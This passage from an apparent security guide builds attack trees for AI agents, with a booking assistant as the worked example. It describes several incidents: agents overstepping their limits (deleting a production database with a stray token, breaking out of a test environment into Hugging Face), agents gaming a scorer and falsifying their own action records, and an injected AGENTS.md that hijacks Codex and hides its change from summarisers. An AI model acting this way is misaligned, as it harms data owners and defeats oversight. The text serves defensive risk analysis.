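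The text a skill links to can also change after the scan. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a harmless test skill, published by the security company AIR in June 2026, passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. The skill pointed agents to a web page, and AIR replaced the page's content after the checks. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) follows the public traces of the case, including the code review, and separates what Hoppe could verify from what AIR claims. The skill file itself never changed, so scanning it again would not have helped.

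### A hostile skill on the booking platform

Van hamme and colleagues do not analyse a hostile supplier. The next tree adds one to their example, using an invented skill that helps the assistant handle refunds:

```
IS6: Customers' personal details and bookings leak          [SAND]
├── 1. A supplier publishes a hostile refund skill
├── 2. The developer installs it from a marketplace
├── 3. The assistant loads it for a refund request
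└── 4. The skill takes effect                               [OR]
    ├── Hostile code                                        [SAND]
    │   ├── The assistant runs a script from the skill
    │   ├── The script finds the password and copies records
    │   └── The script sends them over the network
    └── Hostile text                                        [SAND]
        ├── The model follows the skill's instructions
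        ├── The assistant looks up booking records
        └── The assistant emails them to the supplier
```

The sandbox would stop the script from sending anything, but it would not stop the hostile text from working, because the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox. Even if the developer ran the skill through a code scanner and turned on the sandbox, the records could still be sent out by email.

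A limited database account, by contrast, protects better against hostile text than against the script. If the assistant can read only the bookings of the customer it is answering, hostile text can leak only one customer's records at a time. But the script could read the database password from the working folder and log in with full access, so the developer has to move the password file as well as limit the account.

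The hostile skill also weakens the defence of giving the assistant fewer permissions for email than for the developer's Telegram chat, because a skill can load in both. When the developer asks in Telegram for a list of last month's refunds, the hostile instructions are in the session that can read every customer's records.

Attackers do publish such skills. Acronis found more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that posed as utilities and delivered malware to Windows and macOS, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) covers 3,984 skills, mostly from the OpenClaw marketplace ClawHub. Manual review confirmed that 76 of them, about 2 per cent, were malicious. Snyk (2026) announced 1,467 "malicious payloads" among agent skills, but this is hard to compare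 with the 76 because automated tools flag far more than people confirm.

The chance that the developer installs a hostile skill depends on which skills they choose, so neither count measures it. A popular, well-established skill may be safer than one picked at random. Snyk reported in February 2026 that ClawHub had no signing, security review or default sandbox, so the choice was largely up to the user.

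### What the OX Security figures count

OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*. The components came from npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages), PyPI (its Python counterpart), tool servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine gives the main results, but several of the percentages are not shares of all 542,207 components.

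| Result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | Tool servers that OX flagged |
| 16% ran code at installation or import | Tool servers that OX flagged |
| 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | Skills that OX flagged |
| 0% ran code at installation or import | Skills that OX flagged |
| 44% told agents to send data out | Skills, probably the flagged ones |
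| 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure | Tool servers, but whether all or only flagged ones is unclear |
| 82% were malicious in the first version observed | Base not stated, but probably malicious tool servers |

The 22 per cent is the share of suspicious tool servers, not of all tool servers, that try to hijack agents. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many servers were flagged, so we cannot use the figure to estimate the chance that a particular server is hostile. The figure still supports the split in the tree, because among flagged servers, injection and tool poisoning were more common than code that runs at installation.

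Despite the zero for skills, Acronis found hundreds that delivered malware. OX's category covers code that runs when someone installs or imports a component, whereas a skill's script usually runs later, when the agent follows the skill's instructions. A developer who took the zero to mean that skills need no code scan would miss the cases Acronis found.

The 82 per cent figure also depends on when OX began watching. The first version OX observed may not have been the first published, so some of these servers could have been clean earlier. Patterns elsewhere were quite different, such as the copied skills that turned hostile later and the wave of account takeovers in May, so an analyst should estimate the leaves of the first stage separately for each kind of component.

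OX Security sells security products and benefits if customers think ordinary scanners are inadequate. After an earlier study of a problem in MCP, it added detection of that problem to its platform. This does not make its figures wrong, but the share of components flagged depends on OX's own rules, and Schipper's comparison shows how much such rules can vary.

### An instruction file planted by a package

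Coding agents look in a project for instruction files, which explain how to build the software and which conventions to follow. A common name for such a file is AGENTS.md. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, the company's red team showed how a hostile package can use one to take control of OpenAI's Codex:

```
A hidden change enters the developer's program          [SAND]
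├── 1. A package contains hostile code
├── 2. The project depends on the package
├── 3. Codex builds the project, which runs the code
├── 4. The code writes a false instruction file
├── 5. Codex follows the file, not the developer
└── 6. The reviewer does not notice the change
```

The test project was a tiny program that printed a greeting, and the developer asked Codex to change the wording. The package first checked that it was running inside Codex, so it would have done nothing suspicious on an ordinary computer. It then wrote an instruction file that claimed authority over the developer's request. Codex obeyed and added a five-minute pause to the program. In a comment, it also asked AI systems that summarise code changes not to mention the pause.

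The attack path switches from hostile code to hostile text at the fourth step. A code scanner might catch the package, because a library that prints greetings does not need to write instruction files. If the scanner misses it, a scan of the finished program would find only a pause, which many legitimate programs also contain. A reviewer who read the changed code would see the pause, but a reviewer who relied on a summary might miss it.

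OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of an already compromised dependency. The argument is strong in this example because the hostile package is part of the finished program and could have paused the program without involving Codex. Code that can write an instruction file can generally alter other project files too.

Steering the agent still gives an attacker some advantages. The change that Codex writes stays in the program after the developer removes the package, and it appears under the name of a tool that the team trusts. The attack also works where the code cannot reach the internet. Codex had no internet access in NVIDIA's test, so the package could not have sent stolen files from there, but the attacker's change still got out through the pull request (the proposed change that Codex submits for review). An analyst rating the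 theft of secrets could follow OpenAI and stop at the third step. For tampering with source code, which had no tree in the OpenClaw example despite its high rating, the later steps should have their own leaves.

### The package worms

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. Two waves of worms went through software packages in May and June 2026, and each infected package gave the worm the means to infect others:

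```
The worm infects another maker's packages               [SAND]
├── 1. A trusted package becomes hostile
├── 2. A project already depends on it
├── 3. A developer's computer or build system installs it
├── 4. Its code steals publishing credentials
└── 5. The code publishes hostile versions of the victim's packages
```

The fifth leaf becomes the first leaf for the next victim. A tree cannot contain a loop, so an analyst draws one round of the attack and notes that it repeats. Blocking the fourth leaf protects other people as well as the developer, because an infected computer without publishing credentials does not pass the infection on.

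SC Media, summarising an OWASP review, reports that the first wave, Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million total downloads. Downloads measure how widely the packages were used, not how many computers the worm infected. OpenAI confirmed that the worm compromised two employees' devices and that a limited amount of credential material was stolen. The second wave, Miasma, put backdoors in 32 of Red Hat's cloud services packages and led GitHub to disable 73 of Microsoft's code repositories. Cloudsmith dates Miasma's discovery to 4 June and counts hundreds of affected npm components.

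Both worms used ordinary hostile code, and neither needed a language model to spread. Agents gave the malware new places to hide and new things to steal. The worms exploited configuration files of the coding assistants Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which allowed hostile code to run again later. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* reports that one version also collected keys for AI services and the settings of tool servers. That version could spread through shared build files, changes to repositories and hooks in code editors, so a victim did not need to install an infected package. For that version, the second and third leaves each need an alternative, such as opening a project that already contains the worm.

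The campaign continued in August, when a new version compromised more than 440 npm packages, according to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026). The report estimates that downstream projects had over 2 billion monthly downloads in total.

An infected package could cause every loss the booking platform's developer fears without affecting the assistant. An analyst who lists only the assistant's plugins and skills would miss the packages that the booking platform itself uses, which run on the same computer as the assistant and can access the same files.

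### Poisoned models

An attacker can compromise a model in two ways. They can hide ordinary malware in the model file, where it runs when someone opens the file. They can also change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, either directly or by planting examples in the training data. A model poisoned this way could answer customers normally for months and misbehave only when an email contains a particular phrase.

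The last stage, "it takes effect", needs a third leaf for changed weights, in which the altered model selects the harmful action. These weights do not fit the two existing leaves because they contain no program that a scanner could find or text that a filter could read. The model does not have to treat an outsider's text as an instruction, because training has already linked the phrase to the action.

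The recent cases give much clearer evidence of disguised malware than of altered model weights. Acronis documented malicious payloads disguised as models, datasets and AI applications on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Someone who downloads such a file gets malware, as with a malicious software package. These cases do not show anyone altering a working model to misdirect an agent.

The booking assistant uses Claude over the internet, so the developer doesn't download or train a model. The developer can omit the leaves for a malicious download and for poisoned data in their own training set, but still depends on Anthropic to protect the model. The developer would need both leaves again after switching to a downloaded model. A file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, can show whether anyone changed the file after its release, but not whether the model's training data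 was poisoned.

### What each defence blocks

Suppliers and security vendors recommend many of the same controls, often in a single list. Matching each control to a stage shows that the controls overlap very little.

| Defence | Stage | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Loading | A later hostile release | A hostile first version, or a changed web page |
| Signatures | Becoming hostile | Changes by someone without the maker's key | A hostile file that its maker signed |
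| Provenance records | Becoming hostile | A release from outside the usual build system | A release from a compromised build system |
| Component inventory | None directly | Nothing by itself, but it speeds up the response | Components that nobody listed |
| Isolated installation | Taking effect | Theft by code during installation | Hostile text that the agent reads later |

Pinning means that a project uses one exact version of a component until somebody deliberately changes it. It would have worked in the agent-framework attack, because version 1.26.0 was clean and only the next two were hostile. It does nothing against a component that was already hostile when the developer first chose it, because the project stays on the hostile version. Most of the cases behind OX's 82 per cent were of this kind.

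Pinning is also weaker for components that the developer does not host. When a tool server runs on its publisher's infrastructure, the developer can record a fingerprint of each tool's description and notice if the text changes, as Workloft does, but the publisher can still change the code behind an unchanged description. Workloft also notes that its method treats the first version it sees as good, so it would accept a server that was already poisoned. Pinning would not have caught an attack through AIR's test skill, because the hostile part would have been on the web page the skill linked to.

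A digital signature proves that the holder of a key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the holder is honest. Acronis describes attackers who obtained valid certificates through a series of shell companies and replaced any that the issuer revoked. A signature may also cover only part of what runs. In TrojanPony, a campaign of fake skills, the malware started a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ and placed an altered library beside it for the updater to load. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that researchers found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November 2026, and that one of the skills had passed three automated checks.

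Unlike a signature alone, a provenance record states which source code and build system produced a release. If a thief stole a maker's password and uploaded a package from another computer, the record would be missing or wrong. Mini Shai-Hulud got around this by taking over the build process. Phoenix Security's *Sha1-Hulud / Shai-Hulud* reports that it produced valid provenance records for its hostile releases. The records correctly identified the build system, but the attacker controlled that system.

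An inventory lists every component and its version. It doesn't block any stage of an attack, but on the day of the agent-framework attack a company could have used one to identify which computers to disconnect. For an agent, the list has to include skills, tool servers and instruction files, which conventional package inventories may leave out. The order of steps in the response matters as well as speed. One version of the Shai-Hulud worm deleted the victim's files when it detected that its stolen access token had been cancelled, so the developer should disconnect an infected computer before cancelling its tokens.

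Isolated installation puts a new component in an environment that has little to steal and no open route to the internet. Eric Paulsen of Coder, commenting on the agent-framework attack, recommends installing from an internal store of approved versions, deleting each build environment after use, making credentials expire within an hour and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. These measures work even when nobody recognises the code as hostile, so they protect better than pinning when the first version is already bad. The environment must not be able to request new credentials, because the agent-framework malware tried to request them as well as copy stored ones.

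Installing a skill in isolation does not make its text safe. Once the developer moves the refund skill from the test environment to the real assistant, the assistant reads the skill's instructions while it has access to real customers' records and a working mailbox. The developer then has to rely on the same limits on the assistant's authority and outgoing messages that protect against a malicious email.

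An approval step helps only if each approval is narrow. OX tested this with Claude Code running on Haiku 3.5, an old and fairly small model. A malicious tool server requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then requested a file of secrets and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of the "always-allow" setting. For the refund skill, the developer should approve a specific message to a specific new recipient, and should not give the messaging tool standing approval.

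## The branch for uncontrolled behaviour

The booking assistant can also damage the business when no email is malicious and no component has been compromised. It may get a command wrong or work around a restriction. Because there is no attacker to rate, Van hamme and colleagues use an inherent likelihood, meaning how often the event happens by itself.

The branch has two subtrees, one for errors and one for unauthorised means:

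```
The agent does harm that no outsider directed           [OR]
├── It makes an error                                   [AND]
│   ├── Trigger: the model chooses a wrong action
│   ├── Access: its credentials allow that action
│   └── Barrier: nothing stops the action in time
└── It pursues its task by unauthorised means           [AND]
    ├── Trigger: the permitted way is blocked or too hard
    ├── Access: another way is open
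    └── Barrier: nothing stops the agent from using it
```

Harm in both subtrees requires a trigger, enough access and a missing or failed barrier, so removing any one of these conditions prevents it. The access and the gap in the barriers have often existed for months before a trigger occurs.

The subtrees differ in what happens after a barrier blocks an action. An error normally ends there, but an agent that is still trying to finish its task may try another approach, and sometimes it starts looking for one only because it was blocked.

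### A wrong database command

In IS8, the corruption of booking records, the assistant cancels paid bookings along with the old unpaid ones, as described earlier. Other programs then act on the false records. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue. Restoring a backup would correct the database but would not recall the notices.

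```
IS8: Booking records become corrupted                   [AND]
├── Trigger: the assistant writes a valid but wrong command
├── Access: its account can change bookings
└── Barrier: nobody checks the change before it takes effect
```

Only some of the model's mistakes can be the trigger. A command with a syntax error would fail, and a command that only reads the database would change nothing. A dangerous command is valid, changes the database, and looks much like the correct one.

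Van hamme and colleagues suggest either a read-only database account, which removes write access, or a confirmation step, which holds each change until a person approves it. The sandbox doesn't help, because the assistant has to reach the database to do its job.

How well a confirmation step works depends on what it shows the developer. A developer who sees only the command may overlook the missing condition. The program could instead count the affected records and show that the change would cancel 340 bookings, 290 of them paid. Those numbers should come from the database, since the assistant's summary may repeat its misunderstanding. A read-only account doesn't depend on the developer's attention, but it also blocks correct changes.

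### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane blames the coding tool Cursor, which was running Claude Opus 4.6. A single call to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, deleted the database and the backups stored with it. Crane said this took nine seconds, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

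The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential problem and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It then found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete production data.

```
The production database and its backups disappear       [AND]
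├── Trigger: a login problem, which the agent tries to
│   fix by deleting a volume
├── Access                                              [SAND]
│   ├── The agent finds a token in an unrelated file
│   └── The token allows deletion in production
└── Barriers                                            [AND]
    ├── Railway does not ask for confirmation
    └── The backups are on the same volume
```

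Crane is a customer who was harmed by the incident, and his account criticises Cursor, Railway and the way the industry markets AI safety. But the facts about permissions, which matter most for the tree, have some support elsewhere. The AI Incident Database also records that the token was broadly scoped, and that Railway helped to recover the data and later patched its safeguards.

The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked why it had deleted the database. That answer is weaker evidence than the record of the call because the model wrote it after the event, and such explanations can sound convincing without describing what caused the action.

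The deletion belongs mainly under errors, because destroying production data did not help with a task in staging. The search for a token fits less well there, because the login problem would have stopped the agent if it had used only the credentials it had for the task.

The same thing could happen on the booking platform. Suppose the developer gives the assistant a read-only account to prevent IS8, forgets about it, and later asks the assistant to cancel some old bookings. The database refuses the command. The file with the full-access password is still in the assistant's working folder, so the access node in the tree for IS8 needs a second leaf:

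```
Access to change bookings                               [OR]
├── The assistant's own account allows changes
└── The assistant finds and uses another password
```

The read-only account removes only the upper leaf. If an agent looks for alternatives, the refusal may even prompt it to use the password file. This gives the developer another reason, besides hostile skills, to move that file.

### One stray action or ten attempts

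Suppose there are ten routes by which the assistant could get around a restriction, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected service. Each is open with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others. An assistant that strays onto one of them by accident finds it open 5 per cent of the time. An assistant that tries all ten fails only if every route is closed, so its chance of finding at least one open is

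1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40 per cent.

The routes are exactly the same in both cases. The difference also affects how much the developer gains from fixing them:

| Change | One stray action | Agent tries every route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| Close five of the ten routes | 2.5% | 23% |
| Keep all ten, but make each open only 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 5% |

Closing half the routes halves the danger from a stray action, but an agent that searches for an open route keeps more than half its original chance of finding one. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the developer has to make every route about ten times less likely to be open.

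The 40 per cent figure holds only if the ten routes are independent. If a single configuration mistake opened all ten, trying all of them would be no better than trying one, and the chance would stay at 5 per cent. For real routes, the chance is likely to be somewhere in between, because some share a password or a server and others don't.

A searching agent therefore resembles an attacker in one important respect, because it can switch to another route when the first is closed. Unlike an attacker, it has no use for stolen customer records and does not weigh their price against the cost of an attempt, so the profit calculation of Buldas and colleagues would not predict its behaviour. How often it searches depends on how often its work gets stuck.

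The analyst can combine a fault rate for the trigger with an attack calculation for the routes. Suppose the assistant gets stuck on 50 requests a year and starts looking for a way around the restriction in 2 per cent of those cases. The chance of at least one search during the year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the same routes stay open or closed all year, the chance that the assistant gets through is 0.64 × 0.40, or about 26 per cent. (These are invented figures, like those in the attack–fault example earlier.)

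This calculation also suggests defences that would do nothing against an outsider. The developer can give the assistant an accepted way to report that it cannot do a task, which makes a search less likely. A limit on the number of steps can end a search before the assistant tries every route.

### The Hugging Face incident as a tree

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation give an unusually full record of an agent search. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

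```
Agents break into Hugging Face                          [SAND]
├── 1. Task: agents cannot succeed in the intended way
├── 2. Search: they look for another way to pass
├── 3. Means                                            [AND]
│   ├── Access: they reach the internet and find passwords
│   └── Spread: they share discoveries, and others join
└── 4. Harm: they enter Hugging Face's internal systems
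```

Access and spread are side by side because they overlapped. The agents were exchanging messages before they had any Hugging Face credentials, and they kept doing so throughout the attack.

The task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had not been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw, but some tasks could not be solved that way.

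The agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task. They expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained improperly, so they kept looking for a way to deceive the scorer instead of simply submitting the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that no such check existed and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

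OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident their tasks had no solution. Both motives fit the second node, so the tree stays the same, but the difference matters for prevention. If Wijk and colleagues are right, removing the answers from Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking it.

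The agents reached the internet through a service that supplied software packages to the test environment. Once online, they found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly.

The spread began when one agent, stuck on an impossible task, left a message on the package service asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. About 1,200 eventually used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it quickly.

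OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the board. But among so many agents, even rare behaviour is likely to appear somewhere. If each of 10,000 agents had only a one in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99.99 per cent. All the others could then use it. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of each step for a single agent would badly underestimate the danger from a large group that shares what it finds.

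It is harder to say whether the harm required the spread among agents. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones no single agent of similar ability would have reached. But the agent that posted the working credentials also found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A cautious analyst would add a second path in which one persistent agent does everything alone.

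The harm was serious but limited. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but says the company found no tampering with public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

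When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not yet know whose model was responsible and described an attacker using autonomous agents. That description is still right for Hugging Face's attack tree, where the event is an outside attack, but in OpenAI's tree the event belongs under uncontrolled behaviour. One company's uncontrolled agent can also become another's supply-chain problem, as with the package that Claude Mythos 5 published.

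### The barriers that failed

| Barrier | What it was meant to prevent | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Contact with the internet | Agents could still reach a shared service with outside access |
| Separate environments | Contact between agents | The shared service let agents leave messages for each other |
| Monitoring | Continued misuse | Staff saw early alerts but did not recognise their significance |
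| Production safeguards | Dangerous actions by the model | OpenAI had left them out to measure the models' full ability |
| Hugging Face's data processing | Outsiders' code running on its servers | Flaws allowed a malicious dataset to run code |

The top two barriers both depended on the package service, although they look separate on a diagram. If an analyst had given each a one in ten chance of failing, multiplying the two would put the chance of both failing at one in 100. But a single weakness in the shared service could defeat both, so the true figure could be close to one in ten.

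The monitoring failure began well before the attack. In early May, an agent in training tried to get internet access through the package service because its spreadsheet task depended on online files it could not open. A few days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate.

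Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could, with hindsight, have prompted an earlier response. The alert that led the company to the cause came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

The repairs in early July closed the routes that agents had used, which would have been enough if the problem had been a fault and the agents had taken those routes by accident. But the impossible tasks that triggered the behaviour were still in the benchmark, and the agents could still search.

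After the incident, OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments with the safeguards that had been missing. Its production software and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI was testing its own products and already knew what to look for when it designed the tests. The results still give the analyst a reason not to apply a rate measured in an unprotected test environment directly to a protected product.

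The outside investigation has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information from their report. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found and corrected several errors in its analysis and expect others remain.

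### When agents exceed their scope

A single incident, however well documented, is not enough to estimate how often agents behave this way. More than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but they were influencing each other, so an analyst cannot count them as independent trials. Wijk and colleagues say only that there were at least tens of thousands of agents in total, so nobody can calculate from their report what share left their permitted scope. They also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, which suggests the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models.

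OpenAI's data are more useful for showing which conditions matter. Agents were more likely to join the message board when their task was harder and when they had more room to reason. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent, and found that the model's probing of off-limits systems had increased during part of its training. In some tasks from that part of the training, the model had received a reward after using a forbidden route, which made it more likely to use such routes again.

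A rate from cyber tests is probably too high for the booking assistant, which usually answers customers and is not asked to break into anything. But the agent with the spreadsheet in May had an ordinary office task, so the developer cannot set the rate at zero. The best evidence would come from testing a copy of the assistant with requests it cannot complete and recording what it does next.

### Whether "rogue" implies intent

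In everyday use, a rogue agent is one that has turned against its employer. Many people object to calling a language model "rogue" because the word suggests malice. OpenAI's position, Fortune (2026) reports, is that the models had no malicious intent and acted only to solve the evaluation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune suggested that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating.

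The investigators' report, published a month later, does not support that last suggestion. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the attack to help the group's work on the scorer, and because they generally tended to help other agents. At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious.

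Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. The investigators found clear interest in this in at least 20 per cent of the transcripts, and successful small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, never people.

These findings leave room for disagreement. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating or hiding information may have helped. That explanation would not make the behaviour harmless, because an agent can do a lot of damage while completing a task without wanting to cause any.

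Part of the dispute arises because people use "intent" to mean different things. There is strong evidence that the agents pursued a goal and wrote that their methods were forbidden, but little evidence that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. An analyst can draw the attack tree without deciding whether a model can want anything in the human sense.

Every node in the branch can be an observable condition. On the booking platform, the trigger is the database refusing a command, the access is the assistant logging in with a password it was not given for the task, and the barrier fails if the change takes effect without the developer's approval. Ordinary logs would record all three, and the developer would respond the same way whatever the assistant's reasons were.

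Motive matters when estimating how often uncontrolled behaviour will occur. A model that breaks rules only when its task is impossible is less dangerous in a well-designed deployment than one that breaks them whenever doing so helps. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The analyst can account for that uncertainty in the trigger's value without changing the tree's structure.

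Observable conditions are useful only if the observations are reliable. OpenAI writes that it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found false tool outputs in the transcripts they received. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, the safer design is for the developer to rely on logs kept by the database and the mail server, which the assistant cannot edit, and to use the assistant's own record only as a supplement.

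### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

An attack tree can contain only the steps that somebody has thought of. Few analysts would have included a leaf for agents that turn a package service into a message board and then organise hundreds of other agents. This problem is worse for uncontrolled behaviour than elsewhere in the tree, because there are fewer past cases to learn from and a more capable model may find routes that no earlier model could use. If analysts only added a leaf after each new incident, the tree would still omit routes that no agent has used yet.

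The usual reply is that an analyst can guard a node without foreseeing every method of reaching it. The node "The agent reaches the internet", for example, covers every way of doing so. In the PocketOS case, a rule requiring a person to confirm any deletion of production data would have stopped the deletion, even if nobody had predicted that a login problem would lead to it. Backups in a separate account, with credentials the agent could not reach, would have limited the loss even if the rule had failed.

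For the booking assistant, a handful of such nodes covers most of the serious harms:

| Broad node | Guard that does not depend on the method |
|---|---|
| The assistant changes many bookings at once | The database holds large changes until the developer confirms them |
| It uses credentials outside its task | The password file is on another machine |
| It contacts an unknown address | The network allows only approved destinations |
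| It continues for a long time after a refusal | The program stops it and alerts the developer |

The reply is only partly convincing. OpenAI had guarded a broad node, since its test environment was supposed to have no uncontrolled internet access, but the guard failed through flaws that nobody knew about. A broad guard is itself software, with its own unforeseen weaknesses. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. However, two controls can easily appear independent when they are not, as the shared package service shows.

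Broad nodes also don't help with a harm that is missing from the top of the tree. If the developer has never considered that the assistant might damage another company, no guard on the booking database will prevent that damage. A limit on outgoing connections would still offer some protection, because the assistant needs a connection to harm anyone outside.

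## Steps the three branches share

A limit on outgoing connections has come up as a defence in all three branches. It helps in each because, although the branches start from different causes, most of their paths pass through a few of the same steps:

| Shared step | Hijacked instructions | Compromised component | Uncontrolled behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a credential | The assistant looks up records for an attacker | A skill's script reads the database password | The PocketOS agent uses a token from an unrelated file |
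| Execution of code | The assistant runs an attacker's shell command | An altered package runs when Python starts | The assistant runs a faulty database command |
| Outbound network access | A reply loads an image from the attacker's server | The script sends the records out | Test agents reach Hugging Face |
| Write to a shared system | The assistant saves a hostile note that later sessions read | A worm publishes infected packages | Test agents leave each other messages on a package service |

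A control at a shared step affects every path that uses that step, and so does the control's failure. If the developer of the booking platform moves the password file to another machine, a hostile script can't read it, and neither can a hijacked assistant or one that is stuck on a task. If the developer later copies the file back to fix an urgent problem, all three branches regain a route to the passwords.

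Some harm doesn't require most of these steps. The faulty command that cancels paid bookings runs under the assistant's own account and sends nothing out, so neither the absence of the password file nor the network limit would stop it.

### Four failures that NVIDIA kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, supports this choice of steps. Over six months, the company's red team attacked a range of agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When an attack worked, the team usually found the same failures, whatever software the agent ran on:

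- The agent had no access control. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code. A list of permitted commands often failed to prevent this, because installing a package or running a test also runs whatever code is inside it.
- Nothing limited outgoing connections. Where a strict limit existed, the team had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable.
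- The agent could read secrets in plain text. The team found them in settings files, command histories and code repositories.

The last three failures correspond to steps in the table. Access control differs because it determines who can instruct the agent. Writing to a shared system is not on the list, although NVIDIA warns that an agent can gain the ability to run code by changing a file that another program later runs. The evidence for writing to a shared system as a step comes mainly from incidents, including two described below.

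The red team played an attacker who talks to the agent, usually through chat, so its findings apply most directly to hijacking. The list is good evidence about where to look, but an analyst can't derive probabilities from it because NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many had each failure.

The developer needs more than one of these controls. When a network limit stopped the team from sending credentials out directly, the team could often persuade the agent to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping long-lived secrets away from the agent. It also recommends enforcing the controls outside the model, because the team could talk its way past both system prompts and second models that judged the agent's actions.

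### Counting a shared leaf once

Sharing also changes the arithmetic. In the following tree, with invented probabilities, code running on the developer's workstation can both find the database password and send the records out:

```
Customer records leak                                [AND]
├── A. The password reaches the wrong hands          [OR]
│   ├── x: hostile code runs on the workstation      0.5
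│   └── a: the assistant reveals it in a message     0.1
└── B. The records leave the company                 [OR]
    ├── x: hostile code runs on the workstation      0.5
    └── b: the assistant emails them                 0.1
```

A and B both happen if the code runs, because x is a single event. The usual rules give A and B a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 each. Multiplying these gives 0.55 × 0.55 = **0.3025**, which wrongly allows for cases in which the code runs for A but not for B.

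The analyst can correct this by conditioning on the shared leaf, which means calculating the tree once with x and once without it:

- With x (probability 0.5), the records leak for certain.
- Without x (probability 0.5), the leak needs both a and b, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, so the first answer was about 40% too low. At an OR node, the usual rule gives an answer that is too high. If either A or B were enough to cause the harm, the rule would give 0.7975, while the correct value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.595.

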